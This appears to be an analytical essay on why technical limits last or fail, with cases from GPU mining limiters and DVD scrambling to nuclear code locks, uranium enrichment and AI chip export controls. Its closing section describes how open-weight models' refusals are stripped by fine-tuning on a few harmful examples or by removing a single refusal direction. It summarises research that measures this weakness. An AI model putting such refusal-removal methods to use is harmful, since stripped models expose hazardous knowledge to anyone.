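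Snopes concludes that the government did not mean to kill people. Blum later took a similar view, though National Geographic's *Americans knew their booze was poisoned* reports her adding that officials knew about the deaths and did not stop. Norris held the government morally responsible, but also said that nobody had found a practical way to keep alcohol useful to industry and unfit to drink without making it more or less poisonous. The program officially ended with Prohibition in December 1933.

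### Times to first break

| Limit | In place from | First break | Time taken | Work needed to remove it from the next copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia limiter, version 1 | February 2021 | March 2021 (Nvidia's own driver) | 19 days | Install a driver |
| Nvidia limiter, version 2 | May 2021 | August 2021 (to about 70%); May 2022 (full) | 3 months; about 12 months | Install a program |
| DVD scrambling | Early 1997 | September 1999 | Over 2½ years | Install a program |
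| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | August 2010 | 3 years 9 months; 11 months after the first model without Linux | Plug in a device |
| Denatured alcohol | 1906; Prohibition from 1920 | Undated; widespread by the mid-1920s | Unknown | Redistill every batch |

In these cases, a limit's technical strength was a poor guide to how long it lasted. The experts considered DVD scrambling the weakest of the electronic limits, but it lasted over a year and a half longer than the second Nvidia limiter. Demand explains more of the difference. Miners lost money every day that the limiter worked, and mining software companies competed to recover that income for them. PlayStation 3 users wanted free games from the start, but the limit held until someone with enough skill took an interest. All four limits fell, so these cases can show what speeds up a break but not how often limits fail.

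Whether other people could reuse a break without repeating the work seems to have had little effect on how soon the break came, but a large effect on what happened afterwards. DeCSS spread from one teenager's website to hundreds of sites in under a year, and later users didn't have to understand it. Bootleggers, however, still had to redistill each batch of alcohol years after they learned how. Drinkers didn't each need a still and a chemist, because a syndicate could spread the cost of one chemist over thousands of customers. They could therefore still buy liquor, but it contained any poison the chemist had failed to remove.

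## Which limits were overtaken by rivals and substitutes?

Cryptocurrency miners and DVD owners removed limits from products they already had. But a limit can also fail when almost nobody removes it, because people get the missing ability elsewhere. This happened in the 1990s to the limits on American encryption software and civilian GPS, and is partly happening now to the limits on the AI chips Nvidia designed for China.

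### Export-grade encryption

An encryption key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits. If the encryption method has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try keys until one works, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* explains that until 1996 the US government regulated encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions. The browser company Netscape therefore made a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else.

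There are 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible 40-bit keys and 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible 128-bit keys, about 300 trillion trillion times as many.

In July 1995 the programmer Hal Finney recorded a session from the export version and challenged others to decrypt it. Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, found the key in August after about eight days, using 112 ordinary machines at the institutions where he had worked or studied. Another team had found it two hours earlier. Doligez's machines could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days, but at the same speed they would have needed about 10^25 years to try every 128-bit key, nearly a million billion times the age of the universe. By January 1997 a single graduate student could break a 40-bit challenge in under three and a half hours (Goldberg, 1997, *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*).

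These breaks did not help people stuck with the weak software. They let an eavesdropper read one session, and Doligez would have needed another eight days to read the next one. A bank that wanted stronger encryption still had to get it from someone else.

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used strong methods, with keys far longer than 40 bits. The German company Brokat offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and it ended up with half the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so the limit was also losing American companies sales of other software.

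The survey counted products, not users, and was partly funded by Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the export rules. Hoffman and colleagues also cite a 1996 government study which found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products might be weaker than their labels claimed. So the export limit clearly failed to keep strong encryption from being available abroad, but it may have done much better at limiting how many people used it. In a mailing-list post, *Re: SSL message broken*, Metzger (1995) estimated that 99% of the public used the export version, even in the United States, because Netscape couldn't offer the strong version for download. That figure was surely a guess, but most people do use whatever is easiest to get. If the government's aim was to read ordinary people's messages, the limit probably helped for years.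 It did little against a foreign government or a careful criminal, who could buy one of the 167 products.

The government relaxed the rules in stages. In late 1996 it began to allow exports with 56-bit keys if the seller also planned products that would let someone recover the keys. There are 65,536 times as many possible 56-bit keys as 40-bit ones. New regulations on January 14, 2000 made strong encryption much simpler to export. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* notes that the government still reviewed products before sale and could block sales to foreign governments and militaries. Foreign competition was probably one reason for the change, since a presidential advisory group had complained in 1998 about the harm to American sellers.

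The weak encryption remained in use after the rules that had required it ended. Engineers had built weak options into the standard for secure connections so that web servers could connect to export-grade browsers. Many servers still supported those options in 2015, when researchers announced two ways to exploit them.

The first, FREAK, relied on a bug in browsers. An attacker between a browser and a website could get the site to send a 512-bit export-grade RSA key, and the browser would accept it without asking for one, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015). Even at 512 bits, an RSA key is weak because an attacker can factor a large number instead of trying every key. Censys' *The FREAK Attack* reported that 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable at first, though this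 soon fell to 6.5%. The affected sites included that of the National Security Agency, which had originally wanted export-grade keys.

The second attack, Logjam, tricked a browser and a server into using an export-grade version of another method for agreeing on a key. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Halderman, Heninger and colleagues spent a week on calculations for one widely used 512-bit setting, and could then break each connection using that setting in about a minute. Of the vulnerable servers, 82% shared a single setting, so one week of work was enough to attack most of them. Browser makers responded by rejecting such short keys. In *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, Adrian concluded that the old regulations were now directly harming people who used modern encryption, most of whom had never needed an export-grade product.

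### Selective Availability in GPS

A GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver uses the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite, and with four satellites it can work out where it is. The US military runs the system and didn't want enemies to aim weapons with the free civilian signal. From 1990 it therefore added errors to that signal, mainly by making the satellites' timing wander, which was called Selective Availability. Military receivers had keys that removed the errors, while civilian users could expect a reading within 100 meters of their true position 95% of the time.

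Civilians found a way to cancel the errors without the keys. Suppose a station at a precisely known location is 21,000,000 meters from a satellite, but its receiver measures 21,000,040. The station can then broadcast a correction of 40 meters, which nearby receivers subtract from their own measured distance to that satellite. A ship 50 kilometers away can use the correction because the false timing affects both receivers almost equally. The errors kept changing, so stations had to send new corrections every few seconds.

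This method, differential GPS, also reduced natural errors, such as delays in the atmosphere. A ship with a correction receiver could find its position more accurately than it could have if Selective Availability had simply been removed. By 1996 the US Coast Guard was running a network of correction stations, which cancelled the errors that another part of the government was adding. A hostile state could have built a station too. The deliberate errors still affected mostly hikers, drivers and others without a correction receiver. During the Gulf War, the military turned Selective Availability off because many of its own troops were carrying civilian receivers.

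President Clinton ended Selective Availability, which added deliberate errors to civilian GPS signals, on the night of May 1, 2000. The White House said the military could now deny GPS to an enemy in one region without degrading it for the rest of the world. Europe was also planning a rival system, which gave the United States another reason to make its own more attractive. At a reference station in Kentucky, 95% of positions fell within 45 meters of the true location with the errors on and within 6.3 meters with them off. In 2007 the U.S. government announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the feature.

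### AI chips made for China

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips above a certain computing speed that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions of its best chips that exchanged data more slowly. When the government tightened the rule a year later, Nvidia designed a chip with a different weakness.

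| Chip | Compared with | What Nvidia reduced | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Link speed, from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second | Computing speed |
| H800 | H100 | Link speed, from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second; high-precision arithmetic | Computing speed for AI |
| H20 | H100 | Computing speed for AI, by about 85% | Link speed; it also had more and faster memory |

The high-precision arithmetic that Nvidia cut from the H800 matters for scientific simulations but hardly at all for AI. The H800's slower links to other chips were a handicap, because developers train a large model on many chips that must constantly exchange results.

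The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the total at 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. This figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so it is not the full cost of developing the model. On standard tests, V3 was comparable to leading proprietary models such as GPT-4o.

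DeepSeek mostly designed the model and its training around the slow links. V3 contains many small networks called experts, and in each relevant layer it sends every token, a word or piece of a word, to eight of 256 experts. These were spread over eight servers of eight chips each. Without special measures, the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as computing. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, and the technical report describe several ways of reducing this cost:

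- DeepSeek allowed each token to go to experts on at most four servers. Data traveled once to each server over the slow network between servers, and then over the faster links inside it. This at least halved the slow traffic compared with sending a token to all eight.
- Its engineers arranged the work so that the chips computed on one batch of data while another was in transit. If computing and sending each take an hour, doing them in turn takes two hours, but doing them together can take little more than one.
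- When sending data out to the experts, the chips used 8-bit numbers in place of 16-bit ones, which halved the amount of data.
- DeepSeek avoided splitting individual calculations between chips during training, because that method depends heavily on fast links.

These measures left fewer of each chip's processing units for training, because DeepSeek set aside up to 20 of them for moving data. But they show that a cut in one part of a chip's performance is a weak limit if a buyer can rearrange the work to rely less on that part. A cut in computing speed would have been harder to get around.

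The US government drew a similar conclusion, and in October 2023 it replaced the link-speed test with a limit on computing speed, which stopped sales of the A800 and H800. DeepSeek's report came out more than a year later, so V3 shows what a developer could do with chips that were no longer on sale to it. The H20 complied with the new rule until April 2025, when the government required a license for that chip too, though it relented a few months later.

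US policy then changed from selling China weakened chips to selling it older ones. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing applications to export the H200 case by case. The H200 is a full-strength chip from the same generation as the H100, and by then Nvidia had faster chips for its other customers. The US approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but China restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s ended up in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, but didn't explain why.

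Chinese suppliers have filled part of the gap. The research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Nvidia's shipments therefore fell by about 530,000, while Huawei's rose by at most about 270,000, roughly half as much. Huawei's chief has claimed that its chips already outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Huawei acknowledged that figures for Nvidia's share were hard to collect, and IDC's count for the first half of the year doesn't support the claim.

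### Did the chip limits slow China or spur its rivals?

The most direct evidence that the controls slowed Chinese developers comes from DeepSeek. Its network design could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that policy and regulatory constraints kept the number to just over 2,000. DeepSeek's engineers also spent much effort on a problem that was far smaller for American developers with full-speed links.

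Chinese suppliers had more than half of the home market by July 2026, but Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Running a finished model seems easier to do on substitute chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), for example, examines how to run DeepSeek's models on a Huawei system. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's newer, banned chips, possibly in data centers abroad. If that's right, Chinese developers haven't found a good substitute for the best chips. It also means they widely got around the controls, which may have slowed them less than the official limits suggest.

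The US government has tried to close that hole. A rule BIS (2026), the US export-control agency, released in November is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits by using restricted chips remotely. From November 19, exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the data center is, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for many exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It is too new for anyone to know how well it works. (Governments could also enforce limits through features inside the chips themselves.)

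Nvidia's falling market share in China supports the case that the controls spurred rivals. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, a figure repeated in the AP story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). IDC puts the share at 34% in early 2026, and nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers it tracks increased their shipments. Companies that can't buy Nvidia's best chips have a strong reason to put up with Huawei's, and the money they spend helps Huawei improve its next chip.

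Huang had an obvious interest in blaming the controls, and Beijing caused part of the fall in Nvidia's share. The Chinese government kept out the H200s in Hong Kong, which are almost as numerous as all the AI chips Nvidia shipped to China in the first half of the year. A researcher quoted by Technopolis News thinks Beijing would rather build up demand for Chinese chips than rely on better American ones. Beijing might have wanted this even without the controls, although they gave it a very good argument for doing so.

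DeepSeek's efficiency is also weaker evidence than it first appears that chip limits spurred innovation. The slow links between chips gave its engineers a reason to economize, but most of their methods would save money on unrestricted chips too. A developer that got twice as much from each chip would still be better off with 16,000 chips than with 2,000.

Both arguments are probably right, but over different periods. The export controls made it harder for Chinese companies to train large models in the years after 2022, but they also enlarged the market for rival chipmakers that may eventually make the controls pointless. Which effect matters more depends on how soon Huawei's chips can match Nvidia's for training models, not just in the number sold. Even a good substitute takes years to replace a supplier as large as Nvidia, because Huawei has to manufacture every chip, whereas people could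 simply copy DeCSS.

### Bypassed, irrelevant or withdrawn

People bypass a limit when they keep using the capped product but get the missing ability anyway. Ships' crews did this with GPS corrections, and DeepSeek partly did it with the H800. The limit's owner may still be able to repair it, as the US government did when it switched from limiting link speed to limiting computing speed.

Rivals make a limit irrelevant when they offer another product with the ability it blocks. The limit on Netscape's browser still worked as intended, but it didn't matter to a German bank that had bought Brokat's software. Tightening the limit in this situation doesn't help, and it may do harm by giving the remaining customers another reason to leave.

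The owner can also withdraw a limit. Owners often do this after one of the other two outcomes, but they can also do it because the limit no longer has a purpose, as when Nvidia dropped its mining limiter after Ethereum mining ended. The withdrawal date is therefore a poor guide to when a limit stopped working. The United States stopped restricting most encryption exports in January 2000, years after foreign banks could buy strong encryption elsewhere and 15 years before browser makers stopped accepting the weak keys.

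## Which limits lasted, and what did they have in common?

Some limits have held for decades. The United States has put code locks on nuclear weapons since the early 1960s, and there is no public record of anyone getting past one, even though everything needed for the explosion is inside the weapon. Hybrid seed, reactor fuel and banknote detectors have lasted too, for different reasons.

### Code locks on nuclear weapons

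The locks resulted from an inspection of allied air bases in Europe. In Germany and Turkey, the inspectors found planes loaded with American nuclear weapons and ready to take off, with a German or Turkish pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The inspectors asked the sentry at the German base what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to leave, and he said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin retells this in his history of the locks, published on Columbia University's website.

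The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* defines a permissive action link as a device that stops people from arming or launching a weapon until they enter a code. Designers attached the first ones to the weapon's wiring, then realized that a thief could wire around them. They moved the lock deep inside the weapon and later added a protective skin. Cutting through the skin damages the weapon beyond repair. Scientists at Livermore Laboratory had started working toward this in 1961, when they gave up on an indestructible lock and tried to make the weapon useless to anyone who tampered with it. Entering too many wrong codes also makes the weapon useless, and it then has to go back to the factory. A thief with ten guesses at a six-digit code, for example, would have a one in 100,000 chance of finding it.

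Bypassing the lock on a nuclear weapon is also very hard to practice. A console hacker can wreck one machine after another while working out an attack, but someone who steals a nuclear weapon probably has only one, and a failed attempt ruins it. The thief would first have to get past armed guards and a rule that at least two screened people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. A successful bypass would open only that weapon, and the next person to use the method would have to steal another.

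It's hard to tell from public sources how good the locks are. The design is secret, and Bellovin says parts of his account are guesses. He quotes a 1987 book reporting a belief that even someone with the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory couldn't set it off without the code. As far as the public knows, nobody has tested this on a stolen weapon.

For years, guards probably did more than locks to protect American nuclear weapons. In 1974, during a quarrel between two NATO members, the Secretary of Defense learned that many smaller nuclear weapons had no permissive action link, the lock that blocks unauthorized use. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks. Bellovin writes that the secret unlock code at missile silos in the United States was once 00000000. The locks also don't stop other countries from building their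 own bombs, as several have.

### Hybrid seed

A seed company can't guard its product like this, because farmers plant the seeds they buy and get several hundred copies of each. With hybrid corn, though, the copies are worse than the original.

Breeders inbreed two lines of corn until each is nearly uniform, then cross them. Where one line has version A of a gene and the other has version a, every plant in the next generation gets one of each (Aa). Plants with many of these mixed pairs grow much better than either parent. But when Aa plants pollinate one another, a quarter of their offspring are AA, half are Aa and a quarter are aa. The offspring therefore have half as many mixed pairs and lose roughly half of the extra yield.

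Suppose a hybrid yields 10 tons per hectare and each of its parent lines yields 3. A farmer who replants the hybrid's seed can expect about 6.5 tons, and the plants will be harder to harvest because they vary more in height and ripening time. Replanting again does little further harm, because random pollination keeps the share of mixed pairs at about half. The farmer saves the price of new seed but loses 3.5 tons of grain per hectare, so most farmers who grow hybrids buy seed every year.

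Hybrid seed only loosely fits the definition of a capability cap, since breeders wanted the yield and poor copying was a side effect. The limit lasts because farmers never get the two parent lines, which are the part worth copying. The parent lines do breed true, so the company has to keep them from rivals, who could use them to produce the same hybrid every year. Researchers have also engineered hybrid rice that clones itself through its seeds. If farmers could buy such seed, they could replant it without losing yield.

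### Low-enriched uranium

The fuel for most power reactors also lacks the concentration of uranium-235 that a weapon needs. Uranium-235 is the form that can sustain a chain reaction, and it makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share, usually to between 3% and 5% for a reactor. At that level no explosive chain reaction is possible, as Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) explain in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*. Weapon designers prefer about 93%. Only a handful of countries control the technology to enrich the fuel further, so most countries can't turn it into a weapon.

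Enriching natural uranium to 5% is a bigger step than going from 5% to 93%. Enrichment removes uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 142 atoms of it for every atom of uranium-235, reactor fuel at 5% has 19, and uranium at 93% has almost none. So about 87% of the unwanted atoms are gone by the time the uranium is ready for a reactor.

The work of enrichment can be measured more exactly in separative work units, which count how much sorting of the two kinds of uranium atom a task requires. Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, calculates that a kilogram of 93% uranium requires 19.7 kilograms of 5% fuel. Making that fuel takes 143.6 units and enriching it to 93% takes another 58, so 71% of the work is done once the uranium reaches reactor grade. The share is about 90% at 20% enrichment, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and 97% at 60%,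 the highest level Iran is known to have produced.

The shortage of enrichment plants is what keeps reactor fuel from being turned into bomb material, so the limit is strong for a country that buys its fuel. It is weak for a country that makes its own, because that country already has an enrichment plant. Supplying one large reactor takes about 2,900 modern centrifuges. By Holdren's figures, the same machines could instead enrich enough natural uranium for roughly 15 to 30 bombs a year, depending on the design.

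Iran had at least 20,000 centrifuges before the American strikes of June 2025, though they were much less capable than modern commercial ones. It also had 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. In May 2026 Holdren wrote that it was impossible to say how soon Iran could have weapons-grade uranium, because the public didn't know what Iran could still access.

The limit may also weaken without anyone breaking it. Many new reactor designs need fuel enriched to between 10% and 20%, and the US government is paying to develop a supply. Kemp and colleagues estimate that several hundred to about 1,000 kilograms at 19.75% could produce an explosion at least as large as Hiroshima's. They want a ceiling of 10% to 12% for power reactors. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, find this unconvincing and object that a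 lower ceiling would harm nuclear technology. In January 2025, the US nuclear weapons agency was finalizing plans for a study of the risks, according to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025).

### Banknote detection

Many color copiers will not copy money. They check for a pattern of five one-millimeter circles, which Kuhn (2002), in *The EURion Constellation*, identified on pounds, marks and euros. Image editors such as Photoshop use a different test. In *Software Detection of Currency*, Murdoch (2004) found that the software accepted a picture of a ten-pound note containing all the known circles. It rejected a version one column of pixels wider, even with the circles blanked out.

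This limit is technically very weak. Murdoch thought it would be fairly easy to alter the program to skip the check. He later showed, in *Software detection of banknote images* (2006), that some minor changes to a picture also prevented recognition. Software companies can choose whether to include the detector, so a counterfeiter can use a program without it. Techdirt concluded in *Image Software Currency Detector Pretty Much Useless* that nearly everyone had found a way around it.

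The system is still running more than twenty years later. Digimarc, the company behind the software detector, has worked with central banks on it for nearly 30 years, and its contract runs through 2029. Digimarc's *2025 Annual Report* attributes 41% of that year's revenue to this one contract. The central banks are also well organized. Their Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group has 36 central banks and note-printing authorities as members, according to its *About CBCDG*.

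Currency News reports that the group has agreements with manufacturers of color copying equipment. Relatively few companies make copiers, printers and popular image editors, so a few agreements can cover most of what people use. These companies lose very little by agreeing, since hardly any of their customers want to copy money. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, rejected earlier versions of the detector because they mistook too many other pictures for banknotes. That was probably important, because if the detector had kept blocking people's holiday photos, millions of honest users would have had a reason to get rid of it.

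Banknote detection fails the availability test but seems to do well on the usage test, which is the right one for counterfeiting. A single fake note does little harm, and the detector can deter someone who would otherwise have printed a few on impulse. A professional can get past it but still has to imitate the note's other security features. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *CDS* describes the system as only one layer of protection. It's hard to know how many fakes the system prevents, because central banks use it alongside other protections.

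### iPhones and the Xbox One

Apple restricts which software an iPhone can run, and removing the restriction is called jailbreaking. Hackers released the first jailbreaking tool within weeks of the phone's launch in mid-2007, and for years they kept up with most new versions. In 2019 they published a tool that used a flaw in the built-in startup code of every model from the iPhone 5s to the iPhone X. Apple can't fix that flaw with an update.

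The limits on later iPhones have held up much better. As of 2026, no well-known public tool works on the iPhone 16 or anything newer. The tools work on the iPhone 15 Pro, released in 2023, only if its software dates from early 2024 or before. They work on some phones from 2018 and 2019 with software from as late as September 2025.

Apple's updates partly explain why the lock has survived. In October 2015, Apple disabled one jailbreak a week after its release. Owners who want to keep their phones jailbroken often have to refuse updates, including security fixes. Apple also gave people less reason to jailbreak by adding features that jailbreakers had offered first, such as support for other companies' keyboards in 2014 and home-screen widgets in 2020. People who still wanted more freedom could buy an Android phone. That alternative makes the limit matter less, but it may also help the lock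 survive by drawing away some of the people who would have attacked it.

Some people may be able to break into these phones even though no jailbreak is public. In March 2026 Apple patched older iPhones against flaws used by a hacking kit called Coruna. Criminals and spies have good reasons to keep a working method secret, so Apple's limit probably restricts ordinary owners far more than it restricts criminals and spies.

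The Xbox One's defenses lasted over 12 years, Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived* (2026) reported after Gaasedelen presented his attack at the RE//verse conference. TechSpot called the attack the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defenses. According to an account that Schneier quotes, Gaasedelen couldn't see inside the chip, so he had to develop new tools before he could time the voltage disturbances.

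His attack is much harder to spread than DeCSS, which people could simply download. It works only on the original model and is impractical for widespread use, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*. Microsoft had also removed one reason to attack the console by letting owners switch it into a developer mode and run their own programs. On the first Xbox, hobbyists who wanted to do this had needed the same hack as pirates.

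### Speed and altitude limits in GPS receivers

Many GPS receivers stop working if they go too fast or too high, because governments don't want people to use them to guide missiles. Older American rules treated a receiver as a munition if it could calculate positions above 60,000 feet and at 1,000 knots or more, according to Inside GNSS's *U.S. Satellite Export Policy Report Retains GPS Restrictions*. Newer missile controls, which the United States shares with other countries, cover items such as airborne receivers that work above 600 meters a second, or about 1,170 knots (Office of Space Commerce, 2022).

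The older rule applied only when speed and altitude were both high, but some receivers cut out when either one is. Raveon's *COCOM GPS Tracking Limits* describes a Trimble receiver that keeps resetting above 1,000 knots or 18,000 meters. A weather balloon drifting at 20 knots would lose its position above 18,000 meters, even though it is clearly not a missile. This gives harmless hobbyists a reason to look for a receiver without the limit.

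People who want a GPS receiver without the limit have several ways to get one. The limit is often in the receiver's software, and manufacturers have removed it for customers who signed export paperwork, including some who needed to use a receiver in orbit. People can also build a software-defined receiver, which picks up the signal with general-purpose radio equipment and does the calculations in an ordinary computer program. Whoever writes the program can leave out the limit. *Framework for a Software-defined Global Positioning System (GPS) Receiver* (2012) records that the US military was paying for work on such a receiver by 2010, and hobbyists can now download open-source receiver programs.

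This is a mixed case. The limit still covers a great many ordinary receivers, whose owners will never notice it, and it may slow down a small group that has to buy its receivers. But a government that can build a long-range missile can surely find people to write GPS software without the limit.

### Scoring the cases

The table below turns the six earlier questions into conditions that should help a limit last. "Yes" means the condition favored the limit. The scores are rough judgments, and knowing how each case ended makes it easier to fit them to the outcome.

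| Limit | Ability missing from the copy | Outside the user's control | Break hard to pass on | Little skilled demand | Product keeps needing its maker | No uncapped equivalent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear code locks | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No known break |
| Hybrid seed | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Low-enriched uranium | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Held where countries buy their fuel |
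| Banknote detection | No | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | Easy to evade, still widespread |
| Recent iPhones | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Mostly held for ordinary owners |
| Xbox One | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Held for 12 years |
| GPS speed and altitude limits | No | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | Mixed |
| Nvidia mining limiter | No | No | No | No | No | No | Broken in stages |
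| DVD scrambling | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Broken |
| PlayStation 3 | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Broken |
| Denatured alcohol | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | Widely removed |
| Export-grade encryption | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Overtaken by rivals |
| GPS Selective Availability | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Bypassed, then withdrawn |
| AI chips for China | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly bypassed |

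The number of yeses doesn't predict very well whether a limit lasted, because one easy way around a limit can defeat it even if it is strong in several ways. Selective Availability has two yeses but failed because anyone near a correction station could cancel the errors. Banknote detection has only one and is still in use.

The clearest difference between the limits that failed and those that lasted is how many skilled people wanted to remove them. Every limit that clearly failed had plenty of such people working against it, although many of them left the PlayStation 3 alone until Sony removed Linux support. None of the lasting limits faced as much demand for removal. But this reasoning may be circular, because one of the main signs of low demand is that nobody has broken the limit. Banknote detection is fairly safe from this problem, since we know independently that most people don't want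 to print money. It's much harder to tell how many capable people tried to break the Xbox One's protections and gave up.

Where people did badly want the ability, the limits that held usually depended on something they couldn't download, such as an enrichment plant, a guarded weapon or a pair of parent lines. These things can stay scarce even if the method for removing the limit is public. Physicists have understood enrichment for decades, but anyone who wants to enrich uranium still has to get the centrifuges.

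The six conditions also do not fully explain how long a limit lasts. The PlayStation 3 and the Xbox One have almost the same scores, but the Xbox One's lock lasted more than three times as long, probably because Microsoft built a better one. Good engineering can therefore make a lock last many years longer, even when the owner has the device at home.

### Do limits really "rarely" survive?

We can't tell from these cases what share of all limits fail. Most were picked because they were famous, and a broken limit becomes famous much more easily than one that works, because there is usually nothing to report when a limit works. DeCSS, for example, led to a lawsuit, newspaper stories and T-shirts.

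Suppose companies have set 1,000 limits and 50 have failed. If writers record 90% of the failures and 2% of the successes, the record will contain 45 failures and 19 successes. A reader would conclude that about 70% of limits fail, when the true figure is 5%. These numbers are invented, but nobody can replace them with real ones because there is no complete list of limits. Such a list would have to include every appliance with a disabled feature and every machine with a speed limiter that its owner never thought about.

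The record can also make limits look stronger than they are. A limit may have lasted only because nobody attacked it, and breaks that were kept secret don't appear in the record. Both problems affect the nuclear locks and recent iPhones.

Steil's list of devices, almost all hacked within a year, is closer to a proper sample because it tries to cover a whole class of products. But it has gaps, and it ends in 2010, before Microsoft and Sony released consoles that resisted hacking for years. Its failure rate may not apply to other classes of product or to later decades.

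A limit is unlikely to last if it only blocks an ability, skilled people with a copy want that ability, and one of them can pass the result to everyone else. The evidence supports this claim much better than the claim that limits in general "rarely" survive, which is too strong. The narrower claim doesn't depend on how many unnoticed successes are missing from the record, because we can trace what happened step by step, as with DeCSS.

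We are also unlikely to have missed many successes where demand for removing a limit was high. If thousands of people want to remove a limit and can't, they complain, and hackers compete to be the first to remove it. The Xbox One, for example, was well known for being unbroken long before anyone broke it. It is the best counterexample in the table, but its protection depended on a chip that Microsoft had designed for the purpose, and the games were safe only as long as they stayed encrypted outside that chip.

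## What happens to an AI model's safeguards once its weights are public?

An open-weight model's refusals are among the limits least likely to survive, because they only block an ability that is still in the weights, many skilled people want that ability, and anyone who removes the refusals can post the altered weights for everyone else. The PlayStation 3's lock lasted nearly four years. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a free tool for removing refusals, told the Financial Times that Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 kept its refusals for less than 90 minutes, in a story The Irish Times ran as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

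Weidmann used an existing general method in those 90 minutes. It works on one model after another, so somebody only has to apply it again to each new release.

### Why refusals come off so easily

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold harmful information but leaves most of that information in the model. Developers may use thousands or even millions of examples to teach a model to refuse. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, largely undid this training with 100 harmful examples or fewer. So few examples are probably enough because the model already answers harmless requests, and further training only has to remove the exception for harmful ones.

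Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended on a single pattern of internal activity, and that removing this pattern had little effect on the models' other abilities. Later, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) described several distinct patterns for different kinds of refusal, though with a shared core. *Minionese* (2026) cites evidence that a model can still register a request as harmful when its refusal is suppressed, so this recognition may survive without affecting what the model does.

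*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured what models know about dangerous subjects separately from their willingness to answer questions about them. The researchers gave Llama 3 models of different sizes multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, then tested whether the models would write answers to dangerous questions. Removing the refusals made the models far more willing to answer, while their knowledge stayed about the same or improved. The researchers multiplied the two measures to estimate how much dangerous ability a user could access.

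Suppose a small model knows the answers to 40% of dangerous questions and a large one knows 80%, and refusal training makes both answer only 5% of the time. A user can then get 2% of the material from the small model and 4% from the large one, which looks like a trivial difference. If both answer 95% of the time once the refusals are removed, the figures become 38% and 76%, so removing them exposes twice as much additional material in the large model. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in the Llama models, where the gap between versions with and without refusals widened with size. A developer therefore has to test a version without refusals to know what it is releasing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

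### Filters, watermarks, licences and monitoring

Developers publish other safeguards alongside the weights, and filters are the easiest of these to remove because users can switch them off.

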